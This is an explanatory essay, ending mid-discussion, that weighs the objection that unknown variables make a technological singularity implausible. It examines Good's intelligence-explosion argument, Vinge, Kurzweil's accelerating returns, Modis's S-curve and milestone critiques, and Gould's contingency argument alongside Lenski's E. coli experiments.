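# Scientific skepticism about the technological singularity: do too many unknown variables make it implausible or impossible?

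## What is the technological singularity, and what does the objection from unknown variables claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, and was later popularized by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Some scientists and philosophers reject it, in part because of the objection from unknown variables. They argue that technology evolves, and that the course of any evolutionary process depends on more factors than anyone could list, let alone measure. They conclude that a singularity is implausible or, in stronger versions of the objection, impossible. The people who made the singularity famous did not all make the same claim, so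 the strength of the objection depends largely on which claim it targets.

### Four statements of the idea

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological change is one sentence in *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his colleague, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam gives no mechanism or date and does not mention intelligent machines. Later writers credit von Neumann with the phrase, but Ulam does not record which of them put it that way.

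Seven years later, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes Good's argument and treats it as the core of the singularity idea. Suppose someone builds a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess at the principles on which its successors would work.

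Researchers now call the underlying process recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback loops, uses the term even when humans still do almost all of the work or when the gains soon fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion.

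Chalmers restates Good's reasoning as a chain of premises. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond that person's as that person's is beyond a mouse's. His premises are that there will be AI before long; that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He concludes that there will be AI++. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on a singularity happening soon. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. Chalmers keeps this definition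 narrow because the conclusion would be close to trivial if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) drew a claim about the limits of human knowledge from Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive through computers, computer networks, close links between computers and their users, or biological enhancement of the brain, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy with evolution that change would then be fast. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would outpace humans in the same way. Vinge therefore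 described the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded". He distinguished this from von Neumann's remark in Ulam's memoir, which seemed to him to be about ordinary progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

The broadest of the four statements is the law of accelerating returns, the basis of Kurzweil's forecast in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Kurzweil argues that evolution uses the more capable methods produced at one stage to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a process becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, which increases the rate of growth itself. A particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, produces exponential growth until its potential is exhausted, and then a different method takes over.

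Kurzweil applies the law to both biological evolution and technology, which he says continues evolution by faster means. He points to the shrinking intervals between major steps: billions of years for the first cells, tens of millions for the big changes of the Cambrian explosion (the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago), hundreds of thousands for *Homo sapiens*, tens of thousands for fire and the wheel, and by 2001 only a few years for a basic change of technology. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He supports this with charts of computing performance, though critics dispute using them for prediction. He sees the singularity as the nearly vertical part of the curve, where growth is still finite and only looks like a rupture to people with present-day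 minds. He also thinks people can say meaningful things about what lies beyond it, though others disagree.

### Why an objection to one claim may miss another

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), sorted these ideas into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). He argued that the three support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. The strong claim about acceleration is that technology follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions fairly precisely. The strong claim about the event horizon is that nobody can know what a mind smarter than their own will do, which would make such dates worthless once superhuman minds exist. The strong claim about the explosion is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average,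 more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, so progress would outpace the old curve. Extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI, all the way to 2099, therefore contradicts both of the other schools.

Three schools may be too few, since Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term. One, nearly the reverse of the popular picture, is the moment when growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. On that definition, evidence that progress is levelling off would show that the singularity had arrived. Another is a crisis caused by growing interconnection, which raises the rewards of growth and also makes the whole system less stable. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the result of an intelligence explosion as a break in history after which our fate depends largely on how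 we interact with artificial agents.

The word "singularity" has also led critics to suppose that someone is predicting infinity. Mathematicians use it for a point at which a quantity grows without limit, and one version of the argument, which Chalmers calls the "speed explosion", does reach such a point. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and that human-level machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three. The intervals add up to four years, so by the end of the fourth year an infinite number of doublings would have taken place. Sandberg finds few people, if any, who think such infinite progress plausible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that modellers whose equations run to infinity typically expect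 the equations to stop matching reality before the date when that happens. Chalmers uses "singularity" in a moderate sense, for Good's explosion with or without the infinity.

The force of an objection therefore depends on which claim it targets. Proof that nobody can forecast technology decades ahead would seriously weaken Kurzweil's case, because he offers dates. Vinge could accept most of it, since he makes a similar claim about everything that follows superhuman intelligence. Evidence that biological evolution does not accelerate would undermine the law of accelerating returns but not Good's argument, which does not rely on a historical trend. The weak point in Good's argument is its assumption that a better designer can always produce one that is better still, which critics dispute by pointing to diminishing returns.

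### Variables, parameters and complex systems

Critics state the objection in terms borrowed from the study of systems that change over time, like the weather. A variable is a quantity that changes as the process runs, such as the temperature, pressure or humidity of the air at some place. A parameter is a quantity that a model holds fixed and that governs how the variables affect one another. In a simple model of the atmosphere, the strength of incoming sunlight is a parameter.

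A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Small errors in a weather forecast grow roughly this way at first. If an error doubles every two days, it is 32 times as large after ten days. The error eventually stops doubling, because a forecast that is no better than a guess has little room to get worse. Growth like this, which starts exponentially and then levels off at a ceiling, follows an S-curve, or logistic curve.

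The atmosphere, like a brain or an economy, is a complex system, which means that it has many interacting parts and nobody can work out its behaviour by studying each part alone. Some things about such systems are still easier to predict than others. No meteorologist can tell whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but anyone can tell that July there will be warmer than January. That difference in temperature is part of the climate, the long-run pattern of the weather, and it depends on the tilt of the Earth's axis, which does not change with the weather from day to day.

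### The objection in steps

Versions of the objection differ in their detail and in the science they draw on. The reasoning they share has this form:

1. Technology evolves. New techniques arise as variations and combinations of older ones, and some spread while others die out.
2. The path of an evolving system depends on a very large number of factors. In the case of AI these include the supply of chips and electricity, wars, laws, the patience of investors and the problems that researchers happen to find interesting.
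3. Most of these factors are unknown, or they interact, so that nobody can find their joint effect by studying them one at a time.
4. Therefore a singularity is unpredictable, or implausible, or impossible.

Kurzweil cannot easily dispute the first step, since his own law depends on it. Good did not need it, although a critic can reply that AI research is an evolving system whether or not Good described it as one. An unknown factor could affect Chalmers's version in two ways. It could make a premise false, for instance if AI+ turned out to be unable to build AI++, or it could be a defeater, such as a war that destroyed the world's chip factories. Such a war might delay a singularity for a century without weakening Good's reasoning about what intelligent machines could do.

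The fourth step contains three conclusions, and people often shift from one to another. A singularity is unpredictable if we cannot tell whether or when it will happen, implausible if the evidence gives it a low probability, and impossible if something rules it out. For example, rain in Paris on 14 July next year is unpredictable, snow there on the same day is implausible, and a block of ice that stays frozen for good in the open air at 30°C is impossible. None of the three conclusions follows from the first three steps alone.

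The conclusion that comes closest to following from unknown variables is that we can't predict whether a singularity will happen. But it follows only if those variables could affect whether it happens, not just how. Vinge denied that they could. He argued that if a singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation gives such a large economic or military advantage that laws against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He granted that small causes might affect how it goes, and compared the people who set it off to people who start an avalanche. To establish even that the outcome is unpredictable, a skeptic has to show that competition is a weaker force than Vinge supposed, or that enough other forces could counteract it.

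To conclude that a singularity is implausible, the critic needs a further premise that, given what we know, only a small share of the courses technology might take lead to one. Steps 1 to 3 don't supply this premise, because they describe only how little anyone knows about the factors, and an unknown factor may hasten an event as easily as hinder it. The critic therefore has to give some reason to think that the unknowns make a singularity less likely, for example that it requires many separate conditions to hold together, or that evolution has rarely produced anything like human intelligence. This conclusion is also in some tension with the first. Calling a singularity improbable is itself a forecast, so a critic who has just argued that the future of technology can't be forecast must explain how this much can be known.

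Showing that a singularity is impossible requires identifying a barrier that would prevent it whatever values the unknown variables turn out to have. This takes positive knowledge, whereas the other steps appeal to ignorance. Vinge discussed some possible barriers. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines on grounds of principle, and a minority at a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If so, the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) less powerful than a brain. In that case, Vinge wrote, we might never see a singularity, because hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s when engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

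A barrier may also rule out one version of the singularity but not another. Chalmers accepts that the known laws of physics, or simply a finite supply of energy, prevent speed and intelligence from growing without end, which rules out a literally infinite speed explosion. However, he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, and his moderate sense of "singularity" requires only that machines far surpass humans before reaching those limits.

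## Can past acceleration be projected into the future?

Kurzweil's forecast, unlike Good's argument, rests on a historical record of acceleration. If the record is sound, a skeptic who appeals to unknown variables has to explain why those variables have not already broken the trend. Some critics reply that the acceleration comes from the way people compile such records. Others accept that it is real but think it is about to end.

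### How the milestone chart works

The best-known form of the record is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Each dot is an event Kurzweil counts as a major step, from the first cells to agriculture, the telephone and the computer. A dot's horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, with each equal step marking a tenfold change, so billions of years and single decades fit on one page. The dots fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

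On this line, each gap is roughly the same fraction of the time left until the present. If the fraction is one half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by another 500 years later, then by others after gaps of 250 and 125 years. If the series never ended, the gaps would add up to 1,000 years, so infinitely many events would have to happen before today. The line always leads to the present because the horizontal axis measures distance from the present.

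The journalist Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote, and it implied that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that extending the line isn't valid, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot run into the future. He said the chart shows only that the process accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis.

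He is right about the axis, but his reply means the milestone chart does not support any particular date. Suppose each gap were half the time left until 2045 rather than 2005. An event 1,000 years before 2005 would then have a gap of 520 years instead of 500, a difference too small to see on a logarithmic scale.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that the same chart drawn at any date would point to that date. We can check this with the 28 milestones that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis lists in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). From the invention of agriculture, which he dates to 19,200 years before 2000, up to the Internet, each gap between milestones is between 41% and 90% of the time then left until 2000. If we end the list at 1800 and measure from there, each gap from agriculture to the industrial revolution is between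 43% and 93% of the time left until 1800. Someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have got much the same line, pointing to 1800.

The chart still shows that the listed events get sparser further back in time. If they had come once a century, the dots would lie in a flat row, but they slope. The dispute is over whether history sped up or whether people choose and remember events in a way that makes it look as if it did.

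### What fifteen lists repair

The biologist PZ Myers attributes the apparent acceleration to the choice of events. Kurzweil counts the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as steps toward the singularity, but a biologist could divide the ancestry of the cow in a similar way, and the two charts would match for the first few billion years. Modis's list has the same slant. Nineteen of its 28 milestones concern apes, early humans or human history, which together take up the last 28.5 million of 15.5 billion years. The first orangutan and the split between chimpanzees and humans each get an entry, while no other branch of the tree of life is covered in such detail. The spacing between milestones therefore shrinks as the list approaches modern humans.

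To answer the charge that he chose events arbitrarily, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists of key events from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists fall along much the same line. If he had picked events to suit his thesis, lists that other people made for other purposes should have looked different, so their similarity largely clears him of personal cherry-picking.

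It does less about biases that the lists share. Modis, who says he collected the data behind the chart, counts only twelve of the fifteen lists as independent. One arrived without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also calls some of the data weak, including a list that a biology professor posted for a class. In his original study, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he explains that only Sagan's of his twelve outside lists reached the twentieth century, and that he added a list of his own partly to fill that gap. The recent end of the line, which matters most for a forecast, therefore depends heavily on one person's choices.

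People who live in the same century may also share a distorted view of the past. Someone told Modis that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years will know what either one was. If events seem less important the longer ago they happened, any list of important events will have fewer entries from the distant past, even if history moved at a steady pace. Modis admitted that this bias alone could explain the exponential pattern.

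He later answered his own doubt in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that the greatest milestones of the last 700,000 years should still be remembered, and that the few centuries since the Renaissance are too short for people to have forgotten any. His argument is plausible about forgetting, but the Facebook example concerns the opposite mistake, overrating what is new. The lists can't be used to correct that mistake because their only measure of importance is the compiler's decision to include an event.

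### Three curves that look alike

Suppose the acceleration is real. It could still follow any of three curves, which lead to very different futures.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of growth | Time needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | x = x₀e^(rt) | rx | Always the same |
| Logistic | x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | rx(1 − x/K) | Almost constant at first, then longer; no doubling is possible beyond half the ceiling |
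| Hyperbolic | x = C / (T − t) | x²/C | Halves with every doubling |

x is the size of the growing quantity, t is time, x₀ is the size at time zero and r is the growth rate. K is the logistic curve's ceiling, and t₀ is the date when the curve reaches half of K. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at date T, and the constant C sets its scale.

Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. An exponential curve becomes enormous but is finite at every date, as Kurzweil pointed out in his email to Drum. The extended milestone line is hyperbolic because the gaps between milestones shrink to nothing at a fixed date, so it describes faster growth than the exponential growth in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Some models of self-improving AI also produce hyperbolic growth, but for reasons unrelated to lists of milestones.

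Kurzweil also writes about the "knee" of the exponential curve, where growth seems to turn explosive, and thinks that many technologies are approaching it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has objected that an exponential has no knee. Modis makes the same point with a logarithmic plot, on which exponential growth is a straight line. The bend on an ordinary graph depends on the vertical scale. If a quantity doubles every decade, redrawing the graph so that the top of the page stands for ten times as much moves the apparent bend about 33 years later. The lack of a knee removes one reason for thinking that the present is a special moment, but a quantity that doubles ten times still grows about a thousandfold.

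An exponential and a logistic are much harder to tell apart while growth is still far from the ceiling, because the early logistic is nearly identical to the exponential Ke^(r(t − t₀)), where K is the ceiling. Dividing the logistic's value, x, by this exponential gives 1 − x/K, so the logistic is below the exponential by exactly the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. With a ceiling of 1,000, for example, when the logistic is at 50, or 5% of the ceiling, the exponential is at 52.6, and the logistic is 5% lower. The gap is 10% at 10% of the ceiling and reaches 50% only at half the ceiling.

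Early logistic growth is hard to distinguish from exponential growth because few historical statistics are accurate to within 5%, and an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate can account for most of the difference. For example, Modis finds that an exponential fits cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic does, although by 1951 the logistic had reached around 20% of the ceiling he estimates.

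Someone who sees only the early part of a curve therefore can't tell whether the ceiling is twenty times the present level, a million times the present level, or absent. The Alignment Forum's *Technological forecasting* adds that all real-world exponential growth eventually stops. A skeptic can reasonably say the same of computing. But unless the ceiling is known from another source, such as the physics of computation, neither the skeptic nor someone who extends the exponential can tell from the curve whether growth will level off before or after machines surpass humans.

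### Modis's case for an S-curve

Modis rejects the singularity because he thinks large-scale growth is predictable, however many causes affect it, which is nearly the opposite of the objection from unknown variables. World population in the twentieth century depended on epidemics, two world wars and every country's birth and death rates, yet he finds that a logistic curve with only a few parameters fits it closely. He treats the logistic as a law of natural growth, in which the rate depends on both how much growth has already happened and how much remains, as with rabbits in a fenced field. On this view, every exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve, and a forecaster needs to estimate how far away the ceiling is.

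His estimate starts from the knee, which he redefines as the point when a process that still looks exponential begins to have a serious effect on society. He puts the latest point at about 13% of the ceiling, where the exponential is already 15% above the S-curve and observers would notice the difference. He puts the earliest at about 10%, because something that has achieved less than a tenth of its final growth is still vulnerable, like a tree seedling that a rabbit can eat. A short version of the argument, *There Will Be No Singularity*, concludes that growth after the knee is limited to a factor of 7 to 10. His examples in the longer chapter go up to a factor of 14, for oil. In either case about one order of magnitude remains, which he considers too little for a singularity by the middle of the century.

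The lower limit is circular. A technology's importance to society depends on what it can do now, not on what share of its final potential it has reached. Computers were already essential to banks and airlines by 1992. By Modis's own account, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, so it grew about a thousandfold between 1992 and 2012. He expected it to grow less than eightfold further before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, the latest chip in his data, had about 3 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion.

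Modis's population curves show how unreliable an estimated ceiling can be. The logistic curve he fits to the years since 1950 reaches 9 billion people in 2040, when it is approaching its ceiling. The one he fits to the years from the time of Christ to 2000 reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion around 2700. He warns that this second figure could be wrong by up to 75% and that such a distant forecast is closer to fiction than to science. But even if the ceiling were 75% lower, it would still be hundreds of billions of people.

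The fit to United States gross domestic product (GDP) is stronger evidence of a slowdown. Kurzweil had presented GDP growth as exponential because the data correlated well with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Modis objected that a curve can correlate highly with data and still describe them poorly. He compared logistic and exponential fits by chi-square, which measures the distance between a curve and the data, so lower is better. The logistic scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250. A logistic can always fit at least as well, because with a high enough ceiling it approximates an exponential, but that alone would not explain a threefold difference. Modis concluded that growth would progressively slow from 2013 onward.

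However, a good fit with accurate error estimates should have a chi-square close to the number of data points, and there were fewer than a hundred yearly figures. Either the logistic also describes GDP poorly or the error estimates are too small. In both cases, using the curve to locate a ceiling is risky.

In a reply printed with the chapter, Kurzweil argues that GDP is irrelevant because it is not an information technology. He also says the number of transistors on a chip is the wrong measure. His law concerns calculations per second for a constant amount of money, which he says have grown at least exponentially for over a century, through vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He had already written, in the book Modis was criticizing, that each of these technologies followed its own S-curve. Modis answers that such chains of S-curves fit inside a larger S-curve, which also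 levels off, and that growth is slow between one curve and the next.

Both positions need an estimate of the larger curve's ceiling. Kurzweil at least looks for one outside the data. From the matter and energy needed to process a bit of information, he estimates that physics leaves room for further improvement by a factor of trillions. This is the right kind of evidence, but physics may allow far more than anyone can build or pay for. His reply also makes it harder to use a chart that includes agriculture and the wheel as support for the law, because it treats trends outside information technology as irrelevant.

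Vinge, who also replied, asked what level of computation and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. An S-curve that levels off above that point would still produce the singularity in Vinge's sense, so Modis would have to show that it levels off below that point to rule the singularity out. The title of Modis's chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, is broader than its stated target, which is the kind of singularity that Kurzweil describes, during the twenty-first century.

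### The milestone forecasts, and whether AI counts

In his original study, Modis based a forecast on the milestones. He grouped 302 dates from thirteen lists into clusters and derived the 28 milestones from those clusters. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are equally important, halving the time until the next milestone doubles the complexity added. He then fitted two curves to these complexity values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date.

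The logistic fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, and Modis concluded that the growth of complexity had peaked around 1990. Neither confidence level is low enough to reject its curve, and he later called the quality of the fit a weak argument. The gaps after the Renaissance, of 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, show why. The first three shrink quickly, and only the last, which is a tenth shorter than the one before, suggests a slowdown. That gap runs from a cluster around nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to one around the Internet and the human genome, and moving either date by a few years would change it. Another study of long-run growth, *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth*, notes that the data are consistent with either a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity.

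The two curves gave testable forecasts. Modis's 2020 update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, reports that the exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The logistic trend put the next milestone around 2033. (The 2002 paper said 2038, apparently because it counted 38 years from 2000 instead of from the last milestone in 1995.) Modis took the absence of the three milestones as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary.

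The forecast that failed was hyperbolic. It was exponential in the milestone number, so each gap was shorter than the last by the same factor, and infinitely many milestones would fall before a fixed date, in this case within 26 years. Kurzweil had already told Drum that such a line could not be extended. But he also estimated in 2001 that progress doubles every decade. At that rate, a step as large as the one from 1950 to 1995 should have taken only about ten years after 1995, and the next one less than six. If nothing as important as the Internet arrived between 1995 and 2020, that counts against his claim as well.

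But the claim that no comparable milestone appeared is a judgement. A compiler who favoured the exponential trend could fill the three dates with the smartphone (2007), the AlphaGo program's victory over a leading Go player (2016) and the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots (2017). Modis could fairly answer that none of these matched the Internet when it appeared. His method cannot settle the disagreement, because he assumes that the milestones are equally important and does not measure their importance.

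In 2025, Modis counted AI since 2022 as a milestone, ranked it with the Internet, the transistor and the printing press, and dated its emergence to 2023. That was ten years before the logistic forecast and about fifteen years after the first exponential one, so the logistic forecast was closer, though neither was accurate. The 2023 date depends on his rule of dating a milestone from when society begins to feel its effects. If he had used the invention of the transformer architecture instead, AI would have arrived within a year of the exponential's third date.

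Modis's new study restricts the list to 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. He drew them from three of the earlier lists, one of them partly his own, and from 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the paper names only four scientists who saw the list and added one or two suggestions each. The choice of milestones can change the result considerably. When Modis applied his method in 2002 to thirteen events chosen by another author, Richard Coren, the peak fell around 1860, which he described as exceptionally good agreement with 1990.

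Counting AI also weakens the case for a slowdown. The dates Modis gives in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) put the gaps between milestones since the Renaissance at 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The most recent gap is the shortest on the list, so by his formula the Internet milestone added more complexity than any before it. No point in the data shows a decline. The fitted curve peaks between the Internet and AI, and everything after that is extrapolation. The curve is also sensitive to each new entry. Modis had forecast milestones for 2033 and 2078, but once AI took the place of the first, the second moved up to about 2050.

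Modis does suggest that slowing population growth could cause a decline. The yearly growth of world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the peak of his complexity curve, and a newborn takes roughly that long to grow up and start contributing. He presents this argument as plausible but not proven. He now calls the whole milestone method approximate and says it remains open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

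Modis's forecast could fail in the early 2030s if another milestone as important as the Internet arrived then. Confirming it would take much longer. The first milestone expected to add less complexity than its predecessor is due around 2050, and nobody can calculate how much it added until the next one arrives, which Modis expects between 2085 and 2092.

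## Does chance in evolution make advanced machine intelligence unlikely?

Kurzweil's milestones run from the first cells through the apes to the computer, as if the history of life had been heading towards machines. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that this history had no direction. In his view, humans exist because of a long series of accidents, and would almost certainly not have appeared if the same history had run again. A skeptic about the singularity can argue that if intelligence was a fluke in biology, we have little reason to expect technology, which also evolves, to produce a greater intelligence. This argument works only if chance matters in biology about as much as Gould believed, and matters in the same way in technology.

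### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

Gould made his case in *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the roughly 500-million-year-old fossils of the Burgess Shale. Other palaeontologists had re-examined these fossils and reported a far wider range of body plans than living animals have. Gould argued that if different lineages had survived, today's animals would be radically different. He asked readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life to that time, erasing everything that came after and letting it run again. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again". He called this dependence on earlier events that could easily have gone differently "contingency".

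The biologist Zachary Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, draws on the philosopher John Beatty to separate two senses in which Gould used the word "contingent". In one sense, history is contingent if the same starting point can lead to different results. In the other, an outcome is contingent if it depends on the particular steps that led to it. An outcome that depends on earlier steps can still happen every time if those steps do. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports such dependence and repetition together in bacteria, with frequent cases of mutations that help only after certain others, alongside extremely parallel changes.

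Gould thought natural selection kept evolution within broad channels and left the details to chance, so much depends on whether intelligence is a channel or a detail. Simon Conway Morris, one of the palaeontologists whose work on the Burgess Shale Gould had relied on, reached the opposite conclusion. He argues that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, finds convergence even among microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved a rotating motor for swimming, and members of both groups adapted in similar ways to very hot and very salty water.

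Whether two species count as convergent can depend on whether we compare their anatomy or what they do. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both locate grubs in dead wood, dig through to them and pull them out. The review *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) uses the pair as an example of evolution producing different results, since the bird has a beak and the lemur has fingers. But someone interested only in whether the animals can extract grubs would call them equivalent. A similar distinction applies to machines. Gould may well be right that nothing with our anatomy and emotions would evolve twice, but Good's argument requires only something that can design machines.

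Collecting more examples of convergence or its absence will not settle how likely intelligence was to evolve. Jonathan Losos, one of the review's three authors, says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that both are common in nature and that researchers gain little by adding to the two lists. The record is especially thin for technological intelligence, since apes, crows and octopuses all solve problems but only one lineage on Earth has built computers. That one case tells us little about the odds, because nobody would exist to consider the question in a place where such a lineage had not evolved.

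Gould's argument also does not apply directly to machines. His thought experiment restarts evolution about 500 million years ago, before mammals or people existed, whereas AI research starts from a world that already has billions of people, universities and chip factories. However improbable these were, they now exist, so their improbability does not make further progress less likely. A skeptic who uses Gould's argument has to show that the remaining steps depend on chance as much as the earlier ones did.

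### One population in twelve

Gould regretted that nobody could perform his experiment. The biologist Richard Lenski has been running a small version of it since 1988, when he started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose, and the bacteria double six to seven times before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations the team freezes samples, which it can later revive. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* cannot feed on when oxygen is present. Microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species.

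In most respects the twelve populations have changed in the same direction. All evolved larger cells, faster growth and much higher fitness, measured by competition with the ancestor. Many of the mutations fell in the same genes, though rarely at the same position. Shortly before generation 31,500, bacteria in one population began to use citrate weakly. Soon after generation 33,000, stronger citrate users took over, and the population grew to several times its former size. The other eleven populations also had citrate available, but none had evolved the ability to use it by the 2018 review, after more than 65,000 generations.

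*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) considers two explanations for how the bacteria evolved the ability to use citrate. The trait might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might have required earlier mutations that happened to build up in this population and made citrate use possible. Frozen samples from the population made it possible to test these explanations. If a single rare mutation was responsible, early bacteria should be as likely to evolve the trait as later ones. If earlier mutations were needed first, only the later bacteria should evolve it.

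The team restarted the population from 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate users appeared only in replays that began with bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Blount found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or another 9 trillion descended from clones of the first 15,000 generations. The trait remained very rare even in the later bacteria.

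Later work partly explains how citrate use evolved. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that citrate use would have been slightly useful to the ancestor. But mutations that improved growth on glucose were so much more useful that any early citrate user would have lost the competition, and some of those mutations then made citrate use harmful. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* reports that some of the bacteria had adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of their neighbours, and this altered their metabolism so that citrate became slightly useful again. By then large improvements on glucose had become scarce, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

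This supports the skeptic's case. The preparatory mutations had nothing to do with citrate when they spread, and a biologist at generation 10,000 could not have known that they mattered. If machine intelligence also depends on preparatory steps that nobody can recognize in advance, the number still missing could be none or dozens. But the replays also show that the chance of an innovation changes over time. An estimate based on the first 15,000 generations would have been far too low for the bacteria of generation 30,000, and an estimate based on the whole history of life may be equally misleading about the next century of engineering.

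The citrate story is also unusual among experiments of this kind. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 of them, covering 17 species, and concluded that evolution is often surprisingly repeatable when populations start out closely related. Fitness repeats more reliably than the mutations behind it. In one experiment, biologists took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations at generation 2,000 and gave them a different sugar, maltose. Their fitness on maltose varied widely at first, but within 1,000 generations it was about equal. Results diverge more when populations have more deeply different histories, so Gould's argument may still hold over hundreds of millions of years.

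### Citrate use within weeks

The advantage of using citrate was not very strong in Lenski's experiment, because every population got fresh glucose each day. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich suspected that this explained the delay. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016), they used direct selection, which means growing bacteria in conditions where only the desired mutants can grow. In some flasks citrate was the only food. In others they added a little glucose or glycerol but moved the bacteria to fresh liquid weekly instead of daily, so the bacteria had only citrate to eat most of the time.

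They obtained 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations. Further mutations made the trait efficient within 100 generations. Most of them came from K-12, a different laboratory strain from the one Lenski had used. Six came from Lenski's strain, all by day 63, but these used citrate only weakly. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally active only without oxygen. In both this experiment and Lenski's, the bacteria made extra copies of the gene, and a copy ended up next to a stretch of DNA that switched it on when oxygen was present.

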